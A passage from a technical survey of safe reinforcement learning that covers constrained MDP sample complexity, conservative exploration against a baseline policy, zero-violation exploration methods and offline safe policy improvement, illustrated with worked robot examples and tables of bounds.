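If the limit is set by law, the designer can instead set the training limit to 0.99 and allow a violation of 0.01. The returned policy meets the real limit with the smaller amount of data, but it may earn less. At γ = 0.9, lowering the limit by 0.01 can reduce the return by up to 0.1 points when the slack is 1, and by up to 1 point when the slack is 0.1. Zero violation therefore requires much more data only if the designer also insists on a return very close to the best the limit permits.

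### Do the worst cases resemble real problems?

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, argue that worst-case bounds can be "overly conservative" and give little information about how a method performs on a particular problem. They prove that the number of samples can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Their bound depends on how clearly the best policy can be distinguished from the others.

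Their method uses the linear program for constrained MDPs. The permitted solutions form a many-sided shape, with a best policy at one of its corners. The method first identifies that corner, then keeps refining its estimate of where the corner lies. It also tracks how much of the cost limit its earlier solutions have used, so later ones can correct for their errors. The number of samples it needs depends on the gap between the best corner and the next best.

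The improvement may appear only at extreme accuracy. Without constraints, the new bound is of order

S⁴A·log²(1/ε)/((1−γ)⁴ε × gap)

With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, the method's sample bound falls below the usual SA/((1−γ)³ε²) only when ε is less than about 5×10⁻⁷. With 1,000 states, ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹³. These are upper bounds with their constants omitted, so the method could need less data in practice.

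Jiang and Ye's guarantee also allows a violation of up to ε, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound for strict feasibility. A designer could try to rule out violations by adding a margin to Jiang and Ye's method. If the bound kept the same form and the gap didn't shrink, the extra factor would be 1/((1−γ)ζ) instead of its square. A slack at 1% of its maximum would then require 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times as much.

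The worst case may also not apply for a simpler reason. When the slack is small, a margin reduces the return sharply only if the safest policy earns much less than the best permitted one. For example, the earlier robot that can only walk or run has an optimal multiplier of 1 at any failure limit between 0 and 0.2. Walking never ends in a fall, so a failure limit of 0.01 leaves a slack of only 0.01, but lowering the limit by a further 0.001 reduces the return by just 0.001. The loss from a given margin therefore doesn't grow as the slack shrinks. And if the best policy without a constraint already stays well inside the limit, a small margin doesn't reduce the return at all.

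The methods for strict feasibility in this section set their margin and amount of data based on the slack, so they would use worst-case values even on these easy problems. A method that used the estimated multiplier instead might need much less data.

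## Exploring without falling far below a baseline policy

In conservative exploration, the learner's expected total reward must never fall below 1−φ times what the baseline policy would have earned by that point in training, where φ is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose. If the hand-programmed shuffle earns the robot 0.5 per episode and φ is 0.1, the robot's expected total after 100 episodes must be at least 45.

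Unlike a failure limit, this constraint can delay learning but can't lower the final return, because the best policy earns at least as much as the baseline. If every episode starts afresh, the delay is roughly a fixed number of episodes however long training lasts, but that number grows without bound as φ approaches zero.

### The budget

The learner's budget is its expected total reward so far minus the total that the constraint requires. Let B be the baseline's expected reward per episode. A baseline episode earns B and raises the requirement by (1−φ)B, so it adds φB to the budget, which is 0.05 for the shuffle. An episode that earns nothing reduces the budget by (1−φ)B, or 0.45 for the shuffle.

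*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) builds a learning method around this budget. Its example is a company that wants to test new website designs without letting revenue fall more than 10% below its usual level at any time. The method, Conservative UCB, extends a standard bandit algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB calculates a plausible range for each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest upper limit, which favours options with little data.

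Before trying that option, Conservative UCB recalculates the budget as if every past choice, and the proposed one, earned only the lower limit of its range. If the result is at least zero, it tries the option. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds to the budget. With high probability, this rule keeps the constraint satisfied at all times. The method can also learn B from experience, which changes only a constant in its guarantee.

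### A two-armed bandit by hand

Suppose the robot can shuffle, which earns a known 0.5, or take long strides, which earn an average of 0.6 that is unknown to the robot. For simplicity, assume that its measured average for striding is always exactly 0.6 and that the plausible range after n strides is 0.6 ± 1/√n, cut off at zero.

With φ = 0.1, the robot must at first assume that a stride earns nothing. It shuffles for nine episodes to save 0.45 and uses all of it for its first stride in episode 10. One result isn't enough to raise the lower limit above zero, so the robot can't take its second stride until episode 20 or its third until episode 30. The lower limit rises to 0.02 after three strides, 0.10 after four and 0.27 after nine. Each further stride needs less saving, and the robot shuffles for the last time in episode 43.

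| Allowed loss φ | First stride | Last shuffle | Number of shuffles | Reward lost by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Episode 5 | Episode 19 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 10% | Episode 10 | Episode 43 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 5% | Episode 20 | Episode 98 | 86 | 8.6 |
| 1% | Episode 100 | Episode 519 | 499 | 49.9 |

Halving the allowed loss roughly doubles the number of times the robot shuffles. It shuffles only because its estimate of striding's reward is still uncertain. Striding in fact earns more than shuffling and could never have broken the constraint, so none of the shuffles was necessary.

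### How much regret the constraint adds

For T rounds and A alternatives to the baseline, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(AT) + A/(φB)

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of the constraint, and it grows with time only through the logarithm. The price is inversely proportional to both the allowed fraction and the baseline's reward, because a baseline that earns little also saves little.

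A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until it has built up enough slack to cover the most UCB might lose during training, then runs UCB without checking the constraint. Its regret bound is of order √(AT)/(φB), so the constraint multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. With ten alternatives, a million rounds, B = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 63,000 for BudgetFirst and 3,400 for Conservative UCB.

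No method can avoid the added term in the worst case. Wu and colleagues show that for any method that meets the constraint, there is a problem on which its regret is at least about A/(51φB), as long as B is not too close to 0 or 1. The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so having to meet it in every round doesn't worsen the order of the regret. Having to meet it in every round can still matter in practice. In their simulations, a method that had to meet the constraint only at the end performed very well but fell below the required reward early on.

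If an adversary, rather than chance, determines the rewards, the paper's bound on the added regret rises to order A/(φB)². The paper leaves open whether this increase is unavoidable.

### Why the price is fixed

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the budget doesn't have to grow with the length of training. Let G be the gap between the best option and the baseline. Suppose an unconstrained method loses at most C√n in its first n rounds compared with always playing the best option. The constraint demands only (1−φ)B per round, which is φB + G less than the best option earns. After n rounds of exploring, the learner is therefore short by at most

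C√n − (φB + G)n

This rises at first, while exploring is expensive, and then falls as the learner settles on better options. Its peak is C²/(4(φB + G)). Each baseline round saves φB, so the learner can cover the peak with

C²/(4φB(φB + G))

baseline rounds and never needs the baseline again. Each of those rounds loses G. The length of training appears nowhere.

For bandits, C² is of order A, and the added regret is of order A·G/(φB(φB + G)). The reverse argument gives a matching lower bound, because every method loses on the order of √(An) on some problem and needs a budget to cover that loss. The added regret agrees with the result of Wu and colleagues when G is much larger than φB. It is smaller when the baseline is already good, and zero when the baseline is optimal. The simplest version of the method requires knowing G, but a version that estimates the budget as it runs achieves the same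 order.

The next table applies the formula to a million rounds with C² = 10, B = 0.5 and G = 0.1. Without a constraint, the learner would lose at most about 3,200.

| Allowed loss φ | Baseline rounds, BudgetFirst | Baseline rounds, Yang and colleagues | Reward lost in the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63,000 | 330 | 33 |
| 1% | 632,000 | 4,800 | 480 |
| 0.1% | All | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | All | 500,000 | 50,000 |

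When the allowed loss is below about 0.2%, the constraint adds more regret than exploration does. At one part in a million, the robot could build up an allowance of only 0.5 over all million rounds, enough to try one unknown option once. According to Wu and colleagues, if φ shrinks like 1/T^a, with a between 0 and 1, the added regret grows like T^a in the worst case, so it stays fixed as T grows only if φ does too.

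### Less pessimistic bookkeeping

Methods with the same order of regret can differ greatly in practice. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) gave a version of Conservative UCB access to its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB, while the normal version's was much higher. In that test, underestimating the budget caused most of the delay, and the constraint itself caused very little.

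The new method differs from Conservative UCB in two ways. First, Conservative UCB values every option at the bottom of its plausible range, as if it had been lucky with all of them, while the new method adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single margin for luck. Second, when the budget doesn't allow UCB's first choice, Conservative UCB goes straight back to the baseline, while the new method looks for the most promising option that the budget allows.

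The main test had ten options, with the fourth best as the baseline, an allowed loss of 5% and a million rounds. The reported results are from the one problem, out of 70 such problems, where the new method had the smallest advantage. The better estimate alone cut regret by 43%, the better choice of option alone cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. In a test on real ratings of 40 jokes, with an allowed loss of 1%, the new method again had less than half the regret of its predecessor. But in problems where options share features, the better choice of option mattered most, and it alone reduced regret to that of the version with the true budget.

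A designer can also check the constraint less often. If a manager reviews results only every few weeks, the learner can explore early in each period and use the baseline to catch up before the review. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the added regret disappears from their bound once the reviews are far enough apart. In their tests, less frequent checks helped less when the baseline was better, since there was less to gain by exploring.

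These methods constrain expected reward, so a run of bad luck can still leave the actual total too low. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) constrains the reward actually received, for a baseline whose reward is constant. The constraint adds regret that doesn't depend on T.

### States the baseline would never have reached

A bandit's past choices don't affect what it can do next, but a robot's do. If a robot tries a new gait and falls over, switching back to its baseline shuffle may earn nothing for a while, although a robot that had shuffled from the start would still be upright. Following the baseline therefore may not add to the budget immediately. To know how far it has fallen behind the baseline, the robot also has to estimate what the baseline would have earned on a path it never took.

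In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues considered several ways to state the constraint for a task that never restarts. Comparing actual rewards doesn't work, because even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. Comparing long-run averages ignores the period before a policy settles into its usual pattern, such as the time the robot needs to get up. Averaging over everything the learner might have done would require many training runs, and the robot has only one. They chose the expected reward of the policies the robot has used, in the order it used them.

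Conservative UCRL2 keeps a set of MDPs that are consistent with the data and finds the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable of them. It then estimates the total reward of all its past policies and the new one in the least favourable MDP, and subtracts an allowance for the time each policy takes to settle. If the total is high enough, the agent uses the new policy for a while. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which also provides data that improves the estimated transition table.

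Regret still grows like √T, as it does without the constraint, but the regret added by the constraint can now grow with T too. The bound on the number of baseline steps contains a term of order √T/φ, so cutting the allowed loss to a tenth can make this term ten times larger. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, which fails if some policy leaves the robot lying on the floor forever. The bound depends on the longest time any policy takes to get from one state to another, which can be very large. The researchers don't know whether the assumption or this dependence is necessary.

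Restarting removes most of these difficulties. If every episode begins from the same posture, a bad episode can't affect the next one, and the learner can treat each policy much like an option in a bandit. For K episodes of H steps, Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order

√(SAH³K) + SAH³·G/(φB(φB + G))

where B and G now refer to the reward of a whole episode. The constraint again adds a fixed amount, though it can be large. For a robot with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10-step episodes, B = 5, G = 2 and φ = 0.1, the second term is 16 million. Over 100 million episodes, that adds 0.16 to an average loss of 0.32 per episode. Over 100 billion, it adds 0.00016 to 0.01. The constraint therefore matters most to a designer who can afford few episodes and hardly at all to one who needs a nearly optimal policy.

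Garcelon and colleagues tested both kinds of task. In a small grid world with a pit and 10-step episodes, the allowed loss was 5%, and an unconstrained learner fell below the required reward 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes. A maintenance problem with 121 states had an allowed loss of only 0.1%. Its baseline earned 0.82 per step and its best policy 0.89. Unconstrained UCRL2 broke the constraint 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. The conservative version never broke it but explored more slowly. In a third task, stock control, the conservative version took longer to switch from following the baseline to behaving like ordinary UCRL2 when φ was smaller.

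### Meeting the constraint in every episode

With a budget, the robot can use the surplus from a hundred good episodes to offset a terrible one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring the policy's expected reward in every episode to stay above a threshold, here (1−φ)B, so a surplus from one episode doesn't count in the next.

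StepMix explores within the margin each episode allows. It first computes an optimistic policy, much as UCB would. It then builds a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, with h ranging from 0 (the optimistic policy) to H (the baseline). StepMix calculates a pessimistic value for each candidate and finds the smallest h for which that value is still above the threshold.

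The next bolder candidate may fall below the threshold, but it differs at only one step. StepMix mixes the two at that step so that the pessimistic value of the mixture exactly equals the threshold. If the safe candidate has a pessimistic value of 4.7, the bolder one 4.2 and the threshold is 4.5, the mixing weight is

α = (4.7 − 4.5)/(4.7 − 4.2) = 0.4

If no candidate passes, StepMix plays the baseline and uses the data to improve its estimates.

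This explains how the robot can learn without a budget, and why a small φ slows it down. Suppose it already knows the value of its shuffle well. An untried action at the last step of an episode can lose at most 1 point of reward, so with φB = 0.5 the robot can try that action with probability 0.5 even if it knows nothing about it. With φB = 0.05, it can try the action with probability only 0.05, and needs ten times as many episodes to collect the same amount of data. As its estimates improve, it can depart from the baseline earlier in the episode.

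With high probability, StepMix never breaks the constraint, and its regret is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA·G(1/(φB)² + S/(φB))

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the best possible order without any constraint, and the others don't grow with K except through logarithms. By contrast, the methods for general cost limits that Li and colleagues compare with StepMix have bounds in which the slack divides the √K term itself.

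The fixed terms are large, however. For the robot with 1,000 states, they add up to about 50 billion, compared with 16 million when surpluses carry over, and the √K term catches up only after about 250 trillion episodes. Nearly all of this difference comes from the extra factor S, which may be a product of the proof. As φ shrinks, the bound also grows like 1/φ², while the lower bound of Yang and colleagues grows only like 1/φ. That lower bound is for the weaker constraint on the running total, so it doesn't show whether applying the constraint to every episode increases regret.

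On a random problem with five states, five actions and three-step episodes, StepMix reached the best policy without breaking the constraint in any of ten trials. A higher threshold kept it on the baseline for longer and delayed convergence. A better baseline improved its reward throughout. A standard unconstrained method also reached the best policy but fell below the threshold in early episodes. EpsMix, a simpler variant, randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode. It learned slightly faster, but its guarantee holds only on average over this random choice, so the policy it picks can be below the threshold.

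*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also limits the loss in each episode, but it compares the learner with a cautious policy that it keeps re-estimating from all the data so far. The method follows a UCB policy except when the episode's exploration budget requires overriding it.

### Without a table of states

Conservative UCRL2 and StepMix estimate a transition table, which is impossible when postures and motor commands vary continuously. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) instead uses importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's reward from old episodes by giving more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce than the old policy was. If the old policy took a sequence of steps with probability 0.01 and the new one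 would take it with probability 0.02, that episode counts double.

The robot then keeps a budget as before and tries the new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the total allows it. Under the paper's assumptions, the regret from baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, so the constraint again adds an almost fixed amount of regret. The main assumption is that no policy the robot might consider differs too much from the mixture of policies it has already used. The designer can ensure this by restricting the set of policies, but the regret then measures the gap to the best policy in that set. If the set leaves out the fastest gait, the restriction lowers the final return even though the safety constraint itself does not.

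## Exploring without ever breaking a cost limit

A robot that always gets nearly as much reward as its baseline can still wear out its motors or bump into people while it learns. To prevent this, a designer can require every policy the robot uses in training to keep a separate expected cost within a limit. This requirement is stronger than strict feasibility, which applies only to the final policy.

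A robot with no prior knowledge can't guarantee that it will never exceed the cost limit, because its first policy might already do so. The robot therefore has to start from a policy known to be safe, such as a slow shuffle, whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin d. This margin may be much smaller than the slack ζ, which is the margin for the safest policy available. The designer may not know that policy.

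### Mixing an unknown policy with a safe one

The learner keeps a plausible range for the reward and the cost of every policy. It is optimistic about reward, so it picks the candidate policy with the highest plausible reward. When it sets α, the probability of using that candidate in an episode, it is pessimistic and assumes the candidate's highest plausible cost. Before each episode, it uses this probability to choose between the candidate and the safe policy, and it follows the chosen policy until the episode ends.

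If the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the limit by e, the mixture meets the limit as long as αe is at most (1−α)d. The largest permitted share is therefore

α = d/(d + e)

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses this rule. Suppose each episode has 10 steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the limit on the total cost is 1. The table shows how often the robot may use a new gait.

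| Pessimistic cost of the new gait | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no data) | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 20% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share is never zero, because no episode can cost more than 10. But at a margin of 0.1, the robot shuffles for 90 episodes on average before it first tries the new gait, compared with 9 at a margin of 1.

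The margin's effect on regret follows from the same rule. Zuo and Stradi only consider candidates that would meet the limit under the most favourable cost estimates, so e is at most the width of the plausible range. After n tries, that width is roughly of order 1/√n. The robot runs e/d safe episodes per try on average, so K tries require about √K/d safe episodes in total. Each safe episode can lose a fixed amount of reward, so regret is of order √K/d.

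Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, search directly for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost meets the limit. At first, even the safe policy may fail this test, because its own cost estimate is too uncertain. The learner then runs the safe policy to collect data, which takes on the order of 1/d² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. After that, it can certify a mixture that gives the best permitted policy a share of at least

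(d − uncertainty about the safe policy)/(d − uncertainty about the safe policy + uncertainty about the best policy)

With a margin of 0.5 and uncertainties of 0.1 and 1.6, the share is 0.4/2, or 20%. The proof uses this mixture only to show that some policy with a good reward passes the test. The learner doesn't need to compute it or know the best policy.

### What zero violation adds to regret

Liu and colleagues introduced OptPess-LP, an early method of this kind, in 2021, and Bura and colleagues introduced DOPE in 2022. Zuo and Stradi's survey of earlier work lists a main regret term of order √K/d for both methods, though DOPE improves the dependence on the number of states. The table shows how regret depends on the number of episodes K and on the margin, for margins of at most 1, and omits all other factors.

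| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, 2021 | √K/d + 1/d² |
| DOPE, 2022 | Main term √K/d |
| OPSE-LCMDP, Kitamura and colleagues, 2025 | √K/d + 1/d² |
| MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi, 2026 | √K/ζ + 1/(dζ) |
| Lower bound, Zuo and Stradi, 2026 | √K/ζ + 1/(dζ) |

Regret also grows like √K without a constraint, so requiring safety doesn't change the growth rate. But if regret is 10 times larger, it takes 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. This matches the 1/ζ² factor in the amount of data needed to return a single policy with no violation.

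OptPess-LP and DOPE need a table of states. Kitamura and colleagues instead describe states and actions by features and assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in them, so the computation doesn't depend on the number of states. An earlier method for this setting has no 1/d factor in its regret bound, but it can break the cost limit while learning. Its computation also grows like K^H for K episodes of H steps, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps. Apart from the margin, the new method's regret bound is larger than the earlier one's by a factor of H² times the number of features, which is 1,000 for 10 features and 10 steps.

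In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues still called it an open question whether any method could remove the factor 1/d. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi found that a learner can replace d with the larger ζ in the main term but can't remove the dependence on slack altogether.

MA-OPS first uses the mixing rule to search for a safer policy, stopping once it finds one whose guaranteed margin is at least half the largest margin that still seems possible. It then replaces the original safe policy with this one and starts learning for reward. With K = 1,000,000 episodes, d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the older form of the bound gives about 110,000 and the new one 11,000, compared with 1,000 for √K alone.

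### Why the slack has to matter

The lower bound uses problems in which each episode is a single choice. Suppose running earns 1 and costs either exactly the limit or 0.000125 more. Resting earns 0.5 and costs ζ less than the limit. Even after a million episodes, the robot can't reliably tell which of the two costs running has. To be safe in both cases, it has to give resting a share of at least

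0.000125/(0.000125 + ζ)

in every episode. At ζ = 0.1, that share is 0.12%, and over a million episodes the robot loses about 620 points of reward even if running was within the limit all along. At ζ = 0.01, it loses about 6,200. With four times as many episodes, the robot can detect a difference half as large, so the share halves and the total loss doubles. This is why the loss grows like √K.

The second term, 1/(dζ), is the order of the number of episodes needed to find a safer policy. Suppose two untried gaits both earn the full reward, but one has a cost ζ below the limit and the other a cost 2ζ above it. The robot doesn't know which is which. A policy that is safe in either case can give the two gaits a combined share of at most 2d/(ζ + 2d), or 17% for d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1. The robot needs on the order of 1/ζ² tries to tell them apart, and with so small a share, those tries take on the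 order of 1/(dζ) episodes.

Zuo and Stradi state their results for losses that may change arbitrarily between episodes. But the lower bound also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the problems used to prove it have fixed rewards.

If every episode starts afresh, a limit on how much worse the agent may do than a baseline policy eventually stops restricting it, so the limit adds only a fixed amount of regret. Under a cost limit, however, the best permitted policy often lies exactly on the limit, and the agent has to stay below the limit by some margin for as long as it is uncertain about the cost.

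Some designers limit the cost of each step, so that a low-cost step can't make up for a high-cost one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) studies such limits but allows violations during learning, so its results don't show how much zero violation slows learning. Its regret bound depends on how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions, and a lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable. A constraint can also make learning easier. If it leaves only policies whose total reward is not random, regret grows no faster than a power of log K.

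Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, achieve zero violation with limits on the expected cost of a step or a whole episode. The gap to the best permitted policy shrinks like 1/√T over T episodes, but the learner must be given a safe policy and its costs in advance. If it is given neither, it has to find a safe policy first, and the total violation is only guaranteed to stay below a constant.

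### A ceiling that more data can't raise

Mixing works because the designer accepts a small chance of a high-cost episode. If the robot is barred from every state it can't prove safe, it may never be able to reach the best policy.

Suppose the robot explores a corridor of eight cells, starting in the first. Each cell has a hazard level, which the robot measures when it enters.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
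|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The robot knows only that the levels of neighbouring cells differ by at most a certain amount. It may enter the next cell if the level of its current cell plus that amount is within the limit. Cell 8 earns 100, and no other cell earns more than 20.

| Assumed largest difference | Hazard limit | Last cell reached | Best return |
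|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 20 |

Every cell is within the limit in all three cases, so the best permitted return is always 100. But tightening the limit from 1 to 0.9 means the robot can reach a return of only 20. More episodes don't help, because the robot can learn about cell 6 only by entering it. Better prior knowledge or a sensor that measures the next cell from a distance would help.

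A limit on expected cost avoids this problem if the robot may randomise. Suppose entering an unproven cell might break the robot, and the designer allows an expected 0.05 breakages per episode. If staying out never breaks the robot, the robot can enter the cell in 5% of episodes, even if it must assume that entering always breaks it. Randomising also lets the robot move gradually from any safe policy to any other, because every mixture of two safe policies is also safe.

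If the robot can't randomise, the set of safe policies can split into separate regions even under an expected-cost limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers policies that always choose the same action in a given state at a given time step. Its guarantee covers only policies that the learner can reach from its starting safe policies through gradual changes, without coming too close to the limit. A larger safety margin can therefore close the only path between two regions.

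The SBSRL method samples a finite number of models of the robot's dynamics and requires each policy to stay within the cost limit in all of them. The true dynamics may lie between the sampled models, so the method also tightens the limit. Sampling more models reduces the tightening needed, so extra computation can raise the return the learner can reach in a case where extra data alone would not.

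The number of models the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL came close to the best return without breaking the limit, while a version that used only the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

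### Falling back on a safe policy mid-episode

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, can switch to a safe policy mid-episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit, it takes the safe policy's action instead.

The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics. Suppose the limit is 10, and the robot has incurred a cost of 4 and predicts a further 3. A penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the robot may take the action. If the designer doubles the weight on uncertainty, the penalty rises to 4, the total reaches 11, and the safe policy takes over.

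The weight that guarantees safety can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and all other constants set to 1, the paper's formula gives a weight of 2,970. If the model's uncertainty were only 0.001, the penalty would add about 3 to the cost of every step, even though a step's true cost is at most 1. The robot would use the safe policy almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate.

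The researchers varied this weight in experiments on swinging up a pole without moving the cart too far to either side. A higher weight made SOOPER meet the limit more reliably and only slightly reduced its reward. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best, but the size of the bonus mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

In another test, a cautious starting policy didn't lower the final return. The researchers trained three safe policies with different degrees of caution for a navigation task with obstacles. SOOPER reached the best performance when starting from each of them, without breaking the limit.

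The quality of the safe policy can still affect learning speed. In an easier version of this navigation task, the researchers halved the goal size from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as its fallback. A competing method started from the same policy but fell back on a simple rule that braked the robot. It also met the cost limit but learned more slowly. Two versions that learned their main policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes.

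SOOPER trains its main policy in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The reward for ending there is a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would still earn. The main policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the safe policy when it can earn more by staying in control. The robot used the safe policy less and less over training. Without these early endings, the main policy kept incurring high costs on two tasks.

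In five simulated tasks, SOOPER never broke the cost limit and did at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. Over five runs on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy while staying within the limit.

The theory also shows why SOOPER can avoid the corridor problem. Its regret over N episodes grows like √N, apart from a factor for the complexity of the dynamics. But the proof assumes that the safe policy would incur no more cost from any state than the best permitted policy would. The safe policy can therefore take over at any point on the best policy's route without exceeding the limit. A safe policy of shuffling that works only on flat ground wouldn't meet this condition if the best route crosses a slope.

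### Smaller steps near the limit

Log-barrier methods need no fallback once training starts from a safe policy. They maximise

reward + ω × log(margin)

where the margin is how far the current policy stays inside the limit and ω is a positive weight. As the margin approaches zero, the logarithm falls without bound. Its pull away from the limit is proportional to ω/margin, so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1.

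The barrier slightly lowers the final return. For the robot that can only walk or run, the best policy under a failure limit of 0.05 has a return of 0.85. With a barrier of ω = 0.01, training stops at a failure probability of 0.04 and a return of 0.84. Lowering ω reduces this loss but leaves the policy closer to the limit, where updates have to be more cautious.

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) choose a step size that never uses up more than half the margin in one update. If the cost rises by 1 per unit of policy change and its curvature is also 1, the longest permitted step is 0.185 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.0024 at a margin of 0.005. Their method learns from people's judgments of which response is more helpful and which is safer. It estimates the direction of improvement by trying slightly altered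 policies, which must also meet the limit.

If the policy class is flexible enough, the guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε⁶ sampled runs to get within about ε of the best return. Most of these runs are used to measure the margin. In the worst case, the margin is of order ε near the end of training, and so is ω. An error in the measured margin then changes the barrier's pull by about ω × error/margin², or error/ε. Keeping this change below ε requires an error of at most ε², which takes 1/ε⁴ runs per update. The analysis allows for about 1/ε² updates, so the total is 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.01, that is a trillion runs, whereas a method that needed 1/ε² runs would take 10,000.

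Ni and Kamgarpour obtained the same order in 2025 for a learner that observes rewards and costs directly. Learning from human judgments adds another factor of 1/ε², because each run needs many evaluators. The bound also contains a term of order p³/ε⁵ for a policy with p parameters. Ignoring constants, this term is the larger one unless ε is below 1/p³, which is about 0.002 even with only eight parameters. The number of parameters therefore matters at most practical levels of accuracy.

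Chen and colleagues compared their method with one that uses a Lagrange multiplier, first on a small problem with six states and three constraints, then on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained only eight of the language model's parameters and used other models to simulate the human judgments.

| Measure | Log barrier | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Small problem, policies over a limit | 0% | 67–69% |
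| Language model, policies over the limit | 0% | 43.5% |
| Language model, smallest margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Language model, final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

After 300 updates, the log-barrier method had gained 0.35 points of helpfulness, about two thirds as much as the multiplier method. Breaking the limit explains at most part of the multiplier method's advantage, since the policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86. The remaining difference could come from the barrier's smaller steps or from its lower final return, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

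## Improving a policy from fixed data

Even a learner that never exceeds a safety limit has to try new policies while it trains, and sometimes the designer can't allow that. The only data may be a log of the robot's hand-programmed shuffle, with no chance to test another gait before it replaces the shuffle. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a log alone. Safe policy improvement also requires that, with high probability, the new policy's reward is no more than a small tolerance below that of the baseline policy that produced the log.

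The designer chooses the tolerated loss and the confidence level. A smaller tolerated loss or a higher confidence level requires more data before the method may change the baseline policy, so with a short log it returns that policy unchanged.

### A threshold on the number of tries

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) applies this rule separately to each action in each state. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. If the count is at or below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. SPIBB gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those above the threshold.

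The table shows one such update for two postures, with made-up counts and values.

| Posture | Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | New policy, N = 10 | New policy, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Short step | 800 | 50 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Upright | Long stride | 150 | 53 | 15% | 0% | 95% |
| Upright | Sidestep | 50 | 55 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Leaning | Short step | 120 | 45 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
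| Leaning | Sidestep | 72 | 49 | 36% | 96% | 36% |
| Leaning | Long stride | 8 | 56 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

An ordinary offline learner treats its estimates as exact, so eight tries would be enough for it to always take a long stride when leaning. SPIBB doesn't allow this at either threshold. At N = 100, it can't change the policy in the leaning posture at all, because only one action is above the threshold and SPIBB has no other to compare it with.

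A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but cannot raise it. It has no safety guarantee, but it was safer and earned more reward than the original in most of the tests by Laroche and colleagues.

### How much data the guarantee takes

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−q, the new policy's true gain over the baseline is at least

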